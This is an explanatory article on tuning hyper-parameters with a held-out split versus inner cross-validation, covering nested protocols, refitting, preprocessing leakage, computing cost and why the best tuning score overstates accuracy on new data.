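# Tuning hyper-parameters on a held-out split or by cross-validation: effects on reported benchmark accuracy

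## What are hyper-parameter tuning, a held-out split and cross-validation?

Hyper-parameter tuning is the search for good values of the settings that a machine-learning method needs before training starts. Researchers mostly do this by training the method under several settings, scoring each result on data kept out of training, and keeping the best. A held-out split and cross-validation are two ways of arranging that scoring. The arrangement matters when reading results on a benchmark, a shared dataset on which researchers compare methods. A method's reported accuracy depends on how well researchers tuned it and on whether they used the same data for tuning and for measuring that accuracy.

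The task throughout is classification, where a model assigns each example to a class. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of examples. Like most of this literature, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) makes the important assumption that the examples are independent draws from one population.

### Parameters and hyper-parameters

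Take 1,000 emails. Each has a label $y_i$, which is +1 for spam and −1 for anything else, and a list of numbers $x_i$, such as word counts. Ridge regression gives every number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers, and predicts spam if the total is positive. Training finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i^\top w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The weights $w$ are the model's parameters, which training computes from the data. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is a hyper-parameter, which must be set before training. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero, so the model responds less to the quirks of these particular emails. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model also responds too little to real patterns.

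Minimizing the training error can't also be used to choose $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty and leaves only the training error to minimize, so no other value can give a lower training error. A search for the lowest training error can therefore always stop at $\lambda = 0$, even when a strong penalty would predict new emails far better.

Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, worked through a small case of the same kind, with a setting that runs from 0 to 1. The value 1 gives the ordinary least-squares line, and minimising the error on the data in hand selects it. Stone instead predicted each example from the others and chose the setting that gave the best predictions. The resulting line stays close to the least-squares line when the two variables correlate strongly, but its slope drops to nearly zero when they hardly correlate.

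Many texts introduce hyper-parameters with k-nearest neighbours, a method that labels a new example by majority vote among the k most similar training examples. Training accuracy is just as useless for choosing the hyper-parameter k, because at k = 1 every training example is its own nearest neighbour and training accuracy is perfect (duplicates aside). Raschka still considers the method an awkward teaching example. It has no training stage and only stores the data, so it has no fitted weights to contrast with k.

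Most methods have several hyper-parameters. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has at least two: the number of trees and the number of features considered at each split (Wainer and Cawley, 2018, *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*). A configuration is a value for each hyper-parameter, such as 500 trees and 20 features. The tuning budget is the number of configurations a researcher can try, or the computing time available for trying them.

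### Training, validation and test data

Tuning requires examples that were not used to fit the weights, and measuring the final model requires examples that were not used for either fitting or tuning. Researchers therefore usually divide their data into training data to fit the weights, validation data to rank the configurations, and test data used only to measure the final model.

Validation data cause most of the confusion because the model is never fitted to them, yet the choice of $\lambda$ depends on them. A different batch of validation emails might have led to a different $\lambda$. The selected model's validation score therefore tends to exceed its accuracy on new data, and this excess is selection optimism. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, extend the point to early stopping, which halts a neural network's training when its score on a monitored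 subset stops improving. That subset counts as development data, whatever it is called. Some authors write "validation set" where others write "test set", so it is safer to check whether any decision in a paper depended on the examples behind the reported score.

The simplest arrangement draws each set once: 810 emails for training, 90 for validation, 100 for testing. Those 90 are a held-out tuning split.

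A single random split can give the training and test sets different class proportions. Raschka illustrates this with the Iris data, which has 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. One random split puts 38, 28 and 34 flowers of the three species in the training set and 12, 22 and 16 in the test set, so the rarest species in the training set is the most common in the test set. Stratified splitting prevents this by keeping the class proportions equal in every part. However, with a single split, stratified or not, 900 of the 1,000 emails are never used for testing.

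### K-fold cross-validation

In K-fold cross-validation every example serves for training and for scoring. The researcher shuffles the data, cuts them into K equal parts (the folds $F_1, \dots, F_K$) and runs K rounds. In round j the method trains on everything outside $F_j$, and the resulting model predicts the labels inside $F_j$. The estimate for a configuration $\lambda$ is the average of the K accuracies:

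$$\mathrm{CV}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\;\frac{1}{|F_j|}\sum_{i\in F_j}\mathbf{1}\{\hat f_\lambda^{(-j)}(x_i) = y_i\}.$$

Here $\hat f_\lambda^{(-j)}$ is the model trained with $\lambda$ on all folds except $F_j$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The number of folds, K, is unrelated to the k of nearest neighbours. With 1,000 emails and ten folds, each model trains on 900 emails and predicts the other 100. If 870 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, CV($\lambda$) is 87 percent. Five and ten are common values of K. When K equals the number of examples, each round leaves out a single example, which is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Stone used this form.

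O'Connell and Speiser (2026) base their analysis in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* on the fact that each example influences the estimate both through its own evaluation and through the models it helps to train. In the ten-fold case, each email is evaluated once and helps to train nine models. Any two of the ten training sets share 800 emails, so the accuracies on the ten folds are far from independent.

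### Three protocols

A researcher can use cross-validation to pick $\lambda$, to measure the finished model, or to do both at once. To keep picking and measuring separate, the researcher uses the ten folds as an outer loop. In each round, one fold of 100 emails is the outer test fold, the other 900 emails are the training fold, and the researcher does all tuning using only the training fold.

| Protocol | Emails that train a candidate | Emails that score it | Scores averaged per configuration | Source of the reported accuracy |
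|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cross-validation | 900 | 100 | 10 | The winner's own tuning scores |
| Outer folds with a held-out tuning split | 810 | 90 | 1 in each outer round | Ten outer test folds of 100, each outside that round's tuning |
| Nested cross-validation (five inner folds) | 720 | 180 | 5 in each outer round | Ten outer test folds of 100, each outside that round's tuning |

Wainer and Cawley found no standard name for the protocol in the top row and called it flat cross-validation. A researcher who follows it computes CV($\lambda$) for every configuration $\lambda$, keeps the configuration with the highest score, and reports that score as the accuracy.

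Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, used the held-out version to compare networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. They ran ten outer folds and split each training fold 90/10 for tuning. Nested cross-validation replaces that single split with an inner cross-validation. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, described it for gene-expression data, which has few samples. Either way, the researcher normally ends each round with a refit, training again on the whole training fold with the chosen configuration.

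Inner cross-validation with five folds scores each configuration on all 900 emails in the training fold, while the held-out split scores it on 90. However, each model trains on fewer emails, and tuning takes about five times as many model fits per configuration, the same ratio as in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026). That study has no outer folds and evaluates every tuning method on the same test data. The choice between a held-out split and inner cross-validation arises whether the test data stay fixed or change from one outer fold to the next.

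A study may use the table's terms without matching any of its rows. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026), a study on predicting how understandable code is, reports nested cross-validation with ten outer and five inner folds. However, it evaluated the best configurations from all ten outer rounds on every test fold. The paper argues that using several configurations reduces bias. But the tuning data of round one include the test fold of round two, so a configuration from round one was chosen partly using that fold's labels. Strict nested cross-validation scores each round's configuration only on that round's test fold.

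Other terms also vary in meaning between papers. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) uses "nested cross-validation" for a scheme that produces better confidence intervals and involves no tuning. Wainer and Cawley use "double cross-validation" as a synonym for the nested protocol, but Stone's "double-cross" is a two-stage way of choosing a model.

The distinction behind the table also comes from Stone's paper, which separates cross-validatory choice from cross-validatory assessment. Stone observes that assessing such a choice takes a "two-deep" analysis, which leaves out one example and then another from those that remain. In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) credit Allen, Stone and Geisser with independently introducing cross-validation, and equate Varma and Simon's nested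 procedure with Stone's two-deep one.

### What a reported accuracy estimates

With outer folds, and with either kind of inner tuning, the reported accuracy is

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathrm{acc}(F_j;\,\hat\lambda_j),$$

where $\hat\lambda_j$ is the configuration that won inside the j-th training fold, and $\mathrm{acc}(F_j;\hat\lambda_j)$ is the accuracy on $F_j$ of the model refit with it. The subscript on $\hat\lambda_j$ is easy to overlook. Tuning may settle on a penalty of 0.1 in one round and 10 in the next, so up to ten different penalties stand behind one published number, and no single model has that accuracy. Errica and colleagues speak for this reason of the performance of a class of models.

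Varma and Simon explain why such an average is still meaningful. Cross-validation tests a training algorithm, which takes in a dataset and returns one classifier. Picking $\lambda$ by its cross-validated error is itself a kind of training, so it belongs in the algorithm, which then tunes on the dataset, refits, and returns the resulting classifier. Nested cross-validation is therefore ordinary cross-validation of this longer algorithm. The same argument applies to tuning on a held-out split, which only replaces the tuning step with one that takes less computation.

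None of the ten models is deployed. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that the models built during cross-validation "were only constructed in order to estimate the prediction error", and that the model for future predictions is trained on all the samples. Wainer and Cawley add that in practice the final hyper-parameters come from a new cross-validation on all the data. The outer loop estimates how well the procedure works and does not affect which $\lambda$ the deployed model uses.

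The final spam filter trains on 1,000 emails, while the models used to compute $\hat A$ each trained on 900. O'Connell and Speiser account for this by defining the target of cross-validation as the expected performance, on a held-out example, of a model trained on a random sample of the reduced size. More data usually help, so $\hat A$ tends to slightly underestimate the final model's performance. This bias is generally small with ten folds and grows as the training sets shrink.

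The error of a particular model can differ from the average error of models trained the same way. Bates and colleagues write $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ for the error, on new data, of the model trained on the dataset in hand, and $\mathrm{Err}$ for the average of that quantity over all datasets of the same size. For ordinary least-squares regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance, they prove that, given the features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$, so it does not reflect whether label noise happened to produce an unusually bad model. This is because the estimate depends on the data only through the residuals, the model's true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and in this setting residuals and coefficients are independent.

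The same theorem covers a single train/test split when the model being evaluated is the one refit on all the data. It does not cover ridge regression or neural networks, though Bates and colleagues cite earlier work in which cross-validation tracked the error of the specific model only weakly. This is a problem for someone about to deploy one particular filter, but much less of one for benchmarks, where a researcher comparing methods wants to know how each performs on datasets of a given size, and $\mathrm{Err}$ measures this.

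Baygin and colleagues count every step that learns from the data as part of the recipe, such as filling in missing values, rescaling, selecting features and setting decision thresholds. In an example they constructed, selecting features on the full dataset before making the folds gives an accuracy of 93.3 percent, while selecting them afresh inside each training fold gives 51.7 percent.

How the folds are drawn also determines what kind of new data the accuracy applies to. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short EEG recordings, or epochs, from 30 people, which amount to 30 independent units for any claim about new people. Assigning the 600 recordings to folds at random would put recordings of the same person in both the training and held-out data. Repeating the procedure might give much the same accuracy each time, but it would be the accuracy for people whose recordings are already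 in the training data.

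## How does tuning on a held-out part of each training fold work?

A researcher who tunes on a held-out split runs a separate search for the best configuration in every outer round, using only that round's training fold. With 1,000 emails, ten outer folds and 64 configurations to choose from, the procedure is:

1. Set aside one fold of 100 emails as the outer test fold. The other 900 form the training fold.
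2. Split the training fold into 810 emails for fitting and 90 for tuning.
3. Train one model per configuration on the 810 emails and record its accuracy on the 90.
4. Keep the configuration with the highest accuracy.
5. Refit by training a new model with that configuration on all 900 emails. Some researchers skip this step and keep the winning model from step 3.
6. Predict the 100 emails of the outer test fold and record the accuracy.
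7. Do the same for the other nine folds and average the ten accuracies from step 6.

The accuracies from step 3 are used only to rank the configurations, not to calculate the reported result. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) argue that this justifies combining an outer cross-validation with a single inner split, because tuning scores can be imprecise as long as each round ends with a good enough configuration.

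Step 4 needs a rule for ties. Accuracy on 90 emails can take only 91 values, so several of the 64 configurations may well share the top score. Baygin and colleagues recommend fixing the rule in advance, for example by taking the simpler configuration. Without a rule, the choice may depend on the order in which the program lists the configurations.

Step 6 should happen only once. If a researcher sees a disappointing test accuracy, widens the search and runs everything again, they have started tuning on the outer test folds.

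### The protocol of Errica and colleagues

Errica and colleagues applied this procedure to five graph neural networks and to simple baselines that ignore the connections in a graph. One of their nine datasets, ENZYMES, has 600 graphs in six classes. Each outer test fold contains 60 graphs, and the remaining 540 form the training fold, which they split 90/10 into 486 graphs for fitting and 54 for tuning.

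They chose configurations by grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per hyper-parameter. The grids held between 32 and 72 configurations. The 32 for the network GIN combine two batch sizes (the number of graphs per weight update), four layouts of layers, two dropout rates (the share of units switched off at random during training) and two early-stopping criteria. The 72 for GraphSAGE combine two depths, three learning rates, two layer widths, two stopping criteria and three ways of combining information from neighbouring nodes.

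A neural network's accuracy also depends on its random starting weights. To keep one unlucky start from deciding a fold's score, Errica and colleagues trained the winning configuration three times in each outer round and averaged the three test accuracies. The reported figure is therefore

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{r=1}^{3}\mathrm{acc}(F_j;\,\hat f_{j,r}),$$

where $\hat f_{j,r}$ is the r-th final model of round j.

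Errica (2022), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Graphs*, explains that the re-evaluation used a single inner split mainly to stay close to the procedure behind most of the earlier results, rather than for statistical reasons. The team also fixed the outer folds and tuning splits in advance, so they were the same for every network. The only split not fixed in advance was a further random one in the final runs, which the networks needed for early stopping.

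### Refitting and early stopping

Ridge regression can be refit on all 900 emails in the training fold, but a neural network that relies on early stopping can't, because some of those emails must be held out to determine when to stop training.

Errica and colleagues dealt with this by again holding out a random 10 percent of the training fold in each final run. On ENZYMES, each final model fits its weights to 486 of the 540 graphs, the same number as each candidate had during tuning and 81 percent of the full dataset. Each final run draws a new 10 percent, so graphs held out during tuning can now be used to fit the weights. Readers can easily miss the extra split, because the paper's pseudo-code passes the whole training fold to the final training call and the split is described only in the text.

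Another option is to record the number of passes over the data during tuning, then refit on all the training data for the same number of passes. *Better by Default* (2024) tests this kind of refit on RealMLP, a neural network for tabular data. After five-fold cross-validation with one stopping point shared by all folds, refitting a single model reduced the benchmark's error score by 2.6 to 5.3 percent across four comparisons. Refitting five models and combining them reduced it by 5.7 to 8.7 percent. These are relative reductions in error, so the gain in accuracy points is smaller. A full refit would also help less in the setup of Errica and colleagues, because their final runs already use nine tenths of the training fold, while a model from five-fold cross-validation is trained on only four fifths of the training data.

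With inner cross-validation, a researcher can also skip the refit and keep the models from the inner folds. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark for tabular models, does this for conventional methods. Each inner model stops early based on its own validation fold, and together the models use all the training data. A single held-out split produces only one model per configuration, so without a refit the tuning examples are never used to fit the weights. The paper describes the best way to combine early stopping, tuning and refitting as an open question.

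Early stopping also affects which configuration is chosen. Tuning can use the same held-out examples both to decide when to stop training each candidate and to rank the candidates. Errica and colleagues typically stopped training only after 500 passes without improvement, because a long wait makes the choice less sensitive to brief fluctuations in the validation score, though it takes more computing time.

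*A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) avoids the problem by turning early stopping off by default. Its models predict when an event such as death will occur and from which cause. With early stopping on, the choice of configuration would depend on both the loss used to stop training and the error measure used to rank the candidates. Training for a fixed length also gave better results overall, particularly for one of the two neural networks. Results from two networks are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that early stopping isn't always the safer choice.

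The data used to decide when to stop training must always come from the training fold. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect of using test data instead, on 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Using the test data to decide when to stop raised the AUC by 0.008 on average and inflated it on 76 percent of the datasets. Using the test data to choose among configurations raised it by 0.040.

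### The size and make-up of the tuning split

A larger tuning split gives steadier scores but leaves fewer examples for training. If a configuration's true accuracy is 87 percent, its score on 90 emails has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13/90}$). Doubling the split to 180 emails reduces this to 2.5 points but leaves 720 emails for training instead of 810.

Both effects damage the ranking less than a reader might expect from these numbers. All 64 configurations are scored on the same 90 emails, so they share part of the error, and that part cancels when the researcher compares scores. Training on fewer emails lowers the accuracy of most configurations, but this can change the ranking only if some lose more accuracy than others. For example, a flexible model that needs a lot of data may score lower than a heavily penalised one when both are trained on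 720 emails, but higher when both are trained on 900. Refitting relies on such reversals being rare.

The standard error depends on the number of held-out examples, so the percentage alone is a poor guide. Ten percent of a training fold with 100,000 examples is 10,000, and the standard error falls to about a third of a percentage point. Baygin and colleagues therefore advise choosing the split based on the absolute number of examples in each class.

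The number of examples from each class matters most when one class is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 emails were spam, a tuning split of 90 would contain four or five spam emails on average, and a random draw could easily produce two or seven. A filter that never flags anything would be about 95 percent accurate on such a split. Stratification fixes the number at four or five, which removes one source of chance variation, but the split still contains very few spam emails. Errica and colleagues stratified both the outer folds and the tuning splits.

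If the outer folds keep related records together, the tuning split must too. In the EEG example, if the outer folds separate people but the inner split is random, recordings of the same person end up in both parts of the inner split. Tuning may then favour configurations that are good at recognising individuals. Baygin and colleagues point out that this can happen even though the outer score remains free of the overlap. The reported accuracy is then a fair measurement of the model's performance, but the model is badly tuned.

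### Preprocessing inside the loop

Most methods transform the data before training. A spam filter might standardise each word count by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Since the means and standard deviations come from the data, the researcher computes them in step 3 from the 810 emails and uses them unchanged to standardise the other 90. In step 5 the researcher recomputes them from all 900 and uses them to standardise the 100 test emails.

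It is a mistake to standardise all 1,000 emails once and repeat only the model training in each round. Sauer and colleagues call this "incomplete resampling", an existing term, and suspect that some people see it as a harmless way to save time.

The effect of leaked information depends on whether it comes from the tuning emails or the test emails. If the researcher computes the means from all 900 training emails before making the inner split, the 90 tuning emails influence the inputs of the models they are used to score, which may bias the choice of configuration. The reported accuracy still describes the resulting model fairly, because the outer test fold played no part in building it. If the means come from all 1,000 emails, the test emails have influenced the model and the reported accuracy may be too high.

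The effect also depends on what the step learns. Standardising ignores the labels, and Roth found that doing it on the full dataset made almost no difference. The same held for steps such as outlier removal and feature encoding, none of which raised the AUC by more than 0.005 on average.

Selecting features by how well they correlate with the label is riskier. Among thousands of words, some will match the spam labels by chance. If the researcher picks words using all 1,000 labels, some of the chosen words will match the labels in the test fold by chance, so they will seem to predict spam there. Roth found a negligible effect with ordinary numbers of features, but an average gain of 0.018 in AUC on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows.

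Roth's averages come from tabular data with independent rows, so they don't show that global scaling is always safe. Baygin and colleagues constructed a counterexample with 240 observations from four batches, such as recordings from four devices. The batches differ in their feature means and in their share of positive cases. Scaling all the data at once gives 88.3 percent accuracy, while computing the means from each training fold alone gives 82.5 percent. They designed the example to make the leak visible, so the 5.8-point gap illustrates how the leak works but doesn't measure its usual size. Fitting a scaler inside each fold takes almost no extra computing, so there is little reason to scale globally.

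Balancing the classes by copying rare examples needs the same care. Copying spam emails before the split can put the same email in both the training data and the test fold, where a model that has memorised it will classify it correctly. The researcher should copy only the emails used for fitting and leave the tuning and test emails in their natural proportions.

Some steps can safely come before the data are split. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) exempts operations that use one example at a time, such as taking the logarithm of a word count. Sauer and colleagues add that the step must come before the first step that learns from the data. Suppose a pipeline replaces missing values with the mean and then takes base-10 logarithms. If the known values are 1 and 100, a missing value becomes 50.5, whose logarithm is about 1.7. Taking logarithms first gives 0 and 2, so the missing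 value becomes their mean, 1. Moving the logarithm to the front would therefore change the method.

Whether to take logarithms at all, however, is a hyper-parameter if the researcher tries both versions and keeps the better one. It then belongs in the search, where it doubles the 64 configurations to 128. Sauer and colleagues think that many users experiment with preprocessing by hand without realising that they are tuning. This tuning is hard to repeat inside ten outer rounds, because users may not remember everything they tried.

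### Counting the cost

Let K be the number of outer folds, C the number of configurations, s the number of times the researcher trains each configuration during one round of tuning, and R the number of final runs per outer fold. The total number of trainings is

$$M = K\,(sC + R).$$

A single held-out split has s = 1, and inner cross-validation has s equal to the number of inner folds. With 64 configurations, ten outer folds and three final runs per outer fold, the held-out split requires 10 × (64 + 3) = 670 trainings, and inner five-fold cross-validation requires 10 × (5 × 64 + 3) = 3,230. The ratio is 4.8 rather than 5 because both methods use the same number of final runs. Setting R = 1, meaning one refit per outer fold, gives the formula of Baygin and colleagues for nested cross-validation.

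For the grids of Errica and colleagues, the formula gives between 350 and 750 trainings for each network on each dataset. Their full study took more than 47,000 trainings, and inner five-fold cross-validation would have required more than 200,000. The network ECC needed more than 72 hours for a single configuration on some social datasets, which exceeded the time limit, and the study has no ECC results for three of them.

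The number of trainings is only a rough guide to computing time. Models in an inner five-fold cross-validation train on 720 emails instead of 810, so each needs slightly less computation. Early stopping also makes the length of every run unpredictable. Running jobs in parallel shortens the wait for results but doesn't change the number of trainings.

The size of the grid often adds more computation than the inner folds do. Baygin and colleagues consider five hyper-parameters with four values each, which make 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and one refit per outer fold, the full grid takes 51,210 trainings, while a single held-out split takes 10,250. Trying 100 random configurations with five inner folds takes only 5,010. A researcher with a fixed number of trainings can therefore use inner cross-validation on fewer configurations or a single split on more.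 For example, scoring 64 configurations with five inner folds takes as many trainings as scoring 320 on a single split.

### One configuration per fold, or one for all

The hyper-parameter values selected in different outer folds can differ widely. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting and avoiding leaks, gives an example with three outer folds and data that contain no real signal, where the selected penalties were 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003.

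The software described in *bioLeak* then trains a final model on all the data. It uses the median of the chosen values, here 0.84, and chooses non-numeric hyper-parameters by majority vote. With several hyper-parameters, the separate medians can form a configuration that was never scored.

Such disagreement suggests that the candidates perform about equally well or that the tuning scores are too noisy to rank them.

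Tuning in only one outer round and reusing the selected configuration in the other nine requires fewer training runs. With 64 configurations and three final runs per fold, it takes 64 + 30 = 94 runs instead of 670. Errica and colleagues found a version of this in the original evaluation of the network DGCNN, whose developers tuned the learning rate and the number of training passes on one random fold and kept those values for the rest.

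Errica and colleagues consider the practice acceptable but warn that it may give suboptimal performance. All ten rounds now use the configuration chosen on one split, so if that split's 90 emails happen to favour a poor configuration, every round is affected. With separate tuning, a bad draw affects only one round in ten.

The shortcut also causes data leakage, because the training fold of round one contains the test folds of rounds two to ten. The reused configuration therefore depends partly on the labels of the emails that later test it. Sauer and colleagues count any such overlap as leakage, even when the tuning and test subsets are not identical. The leak is probably small in the email example, because only 90 of the 900 emails in those nine test folds, about ten per fold, were used to score the candidates. The other 810 influenced the choice only through the models they helped to train.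 The leak grows if the researcher tunes by inner cross-validation in round one, because all 900 emails are then used to score the candidates. Only the first round's accuracy is unaffected, provided that the researcher tuned inside the training fold and not on the first test fold.

A researcher who wants a single configuration without the leak can choose it on separate data kept out of the outer folds. This keeps computation low, but it leaves fewer examples for the outer cross-validation, and the result describes one fixed configuration instead of a method that tunes itself to each dataset.

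## Why is the best tuning score higher than the accuracy on new data?

A tuning score comes from a limited number of examples, so it differs from the configuration's true accuracy by a random amount. Picking the highest score favours configurations whose random error is positive. The selected configuration's score is therefore too high on average, even when each individual score is unbiased.

### The highest of many noisy scores

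Let $a_c$ be the true accuracy of configuration c, meaning its expected accuracy on new data, and let $\hat a_c$ be its tuning score:

$$\hat a_c = a_c + \varepsilon_c, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_c] = 0 .$$

The researcher picks the configuration $\hat c$ with the highest score. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, prove the bias with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several random quantities is at least the maximum of their expectations. Since the chosen configuration can't be better than the best one available,

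$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_c \hat a_c\big] \;\ge\; \max_c a_c \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[a_{\hat c}] .$$

The second gap is test regret, the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong configuration. Selection optimism is the whole distance from left to right.

Its size is easiest to calculate when all C configurations have the same true accuracy and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\tau$. The winner's score then exceeds its true accuracy by $\tau\, m_C$ on average, where $m_C$ is the expected maximum of C draws from a standard normal distribution. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation by Blom,

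$$m_C \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{C-\alpha}{C-2\alpha+1}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 to be on the safe side, which gives 2.33 for 50 configurations. The exact value is about 2.25.

Suppose a researcher tries 50 configurations of a spam filter, all with a true accuracy of 80 percent. On a held-out tuning split of 90 emails, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/90}$, or 4.2 percentage points. The highest of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors above 80 percent, which is about 89.5 percent, or 9.5 points too high. Inner cross-validation scores each configuration on all 900 emails in the training fold. If the 900 predictions behave like independent ones, which is only roughly true, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the highest score will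 on average be 3.0 points too high.

The same calculation for other numbers of configurations gives the following selection optimism, in percentage points:

| Configurations tried | Scored on 90 examples | Scored on 900 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 | 4.3 |

Trying 1,000 configurations instead of 10 only about doubles the gap between the best tuning score and the accuracy on new data, while scoring the configurations on ten times as many examples cuts that gap to less than a third of its size.

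Varma and Simon give a shorter argument that some optimism is almost inevitable. If the scores of C configurations are independent and each is equally likely to fall above or below its true value, the chance that at least one is too favourable is $1-(1/2)^C$. With five configurations, this is about 97 percent.

### Similar and unequal configurations

Real configurations are rarely independent. Two ridge regressions with nearly the same penalty misclassify mostly the same emails, so most of the error is common to both scores and can't help either of them win. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the optimism shrinks to

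$$\tau\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_C .$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the 9.5 points in the example become 3.0, and the 3.0 points become 0.9. At that correlation, exactly one of any two configurations would be correct on about 3 of the 90 tuning emails, compared with about 29 if the configurations made their mistakes independently.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much difference this makes. Their program Orcetra searches automatically over methods and hyper-parameters, and its first version picked the winner on the test data and reported the winning score. Ignoring the correlation and using $\sqrt{2\ln C}$ as an upper limit for $m_C$ gave an estimated inflation of 1.30 accuracy points for a search over about 40 candidates. In a later run, they measured inflation that grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 points, because all candidates were scored on the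 same test rows. Even so, this exceeded Orcetra's typical lead of 0.10 points over the better of two rival programs.

If all configurations make identical predictions, choosing the best one doesn't inflate its score. Inria's teaching notebook *Nested cross-validation* comes close to this case. It tunes a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, over six configurations on breast-cancer data. In the first trial, flat and nested cross-validation both gave 62.7 percent, which is also the share of benign cases in the dataset, so the winning model apparently did no better than answering "benign" every time. Over 20 reshuffles of the data, however, the flat scores were higher overall.

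Optimism also shrinks when the configurations differ in quality. A configuration that is far better than the others wins whatever the noise, so its score needn't be lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between, as part of a study of language-model systems that propose and test changes to themselves. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores and $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The winner's expected lead over the average configuration then splits into two parts:

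$$\sigma m_C \;=\; \underbrace{h^2\sigma m_C}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-h^2)\,\sigma m_C}_{\text{optimism}} .$$

Suppose the true accuracies of the 50 configurations have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, the same as the noise from scoring on 90 emails. Then $h^2$ is one half and $\sigma$ is 6.0 points. The winner scores 13.4 points above the average configuration. Half of that lead is real, so tuning has raised the true accuracy by 6.7 points, and the winning score is 6.7 points too high.

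This bias also affects a researcher who tests one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. In an example from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a change has a true effect of −e and the noise has a standard deviation of e. The change passes the test about 16 percent of the time, and when it passes, its measured effect is too high by 1.53e on average. If e is 2 points, a change that passes would appear to raise accuracy by about 1 point on average when it actually lowers it by 2.

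### A bound that holds for any correlation

The formulas so far need normal errors and a known correlation. A cruder guarantee needs neither. For one configuration trained without the tuning split and scored on its n examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat a_c - a_c| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. The chance that any of the C scores is off by t or more is therefore at most $2Ce^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for t gives

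$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2C/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every configuration's score, including the best one, is within $t$ of that configuration's accuracy on new data. For 50 configurations and $\delta = 0.05$, $t$ is 20.5 percentage points with 90 examples and 6.5 with 900.

*Hyperparameter tuning and risk estimates* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) uses the same argument to bound the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong configuration. If every score is within t of the configuration's true accuracy, the configuration with the highest score can be at most 2t less accurate than the best one. The worst case occurs when the best configuration's score is t too low and the chosen configuration's score is t too high.

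These limits are far above the expected optimism because they must hold for every possible correlation and accuracy. They are more useful for showing how the number of tuning examples needed grows with the number of configurations. Guaranteeing that every score is within one point of the true accuracy takes about 38,000 examples for 50 configurations and about 73,000 for 50,000. The bound doesn't carry over directly to cross-validation, which uses the same emails to score some models and to train others.

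### Which reported accuracies are too high

With outer folds, the tuning scores don't enter the reported accuracy. Once the training fold is given, tuning and refitting produce a definite model $\hat f_j$. The emails in the outer test fold $F_j$ are new to it, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{acc}(F_j;\hat f_j)\,\big|\,\text{training fold } j\big] = \text{true accuracy of } \hat f_j .$$

However noisy the tuning is, even on a single split, it doesn't inflate the reported accuracy, which is measured on the outer test fold. In the example with 50 equally good configurations, the winning score averages 89.5 percent on the held-out split and 83.0 percent in inner cross-validation, but the expected reported accuracy is 80 percent in both cases. Tuning on a single split may lead to a worse configuration, but then the reported accuracy is lower too.

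Flat cross-validation reports the winner's own tuning score, which in this example would be about 83 percent.

All three protocols also have a slight downward bias, because the measured models train on fewer emails than the final filter. Skipping the refit after a held-out split increases this bias, since the measured models then train on only 810 emails. In flat cross-validation, the downward bias opposes the optimism from picking the best score, and Tsamardinos and colleagues note that one cannot know in advance which will be larger. They expect the optimism to be larger when the dataset is small and the researcher tries many configurations. Cesa-Bianchi considers the flat estimate's bias typically small in practice.

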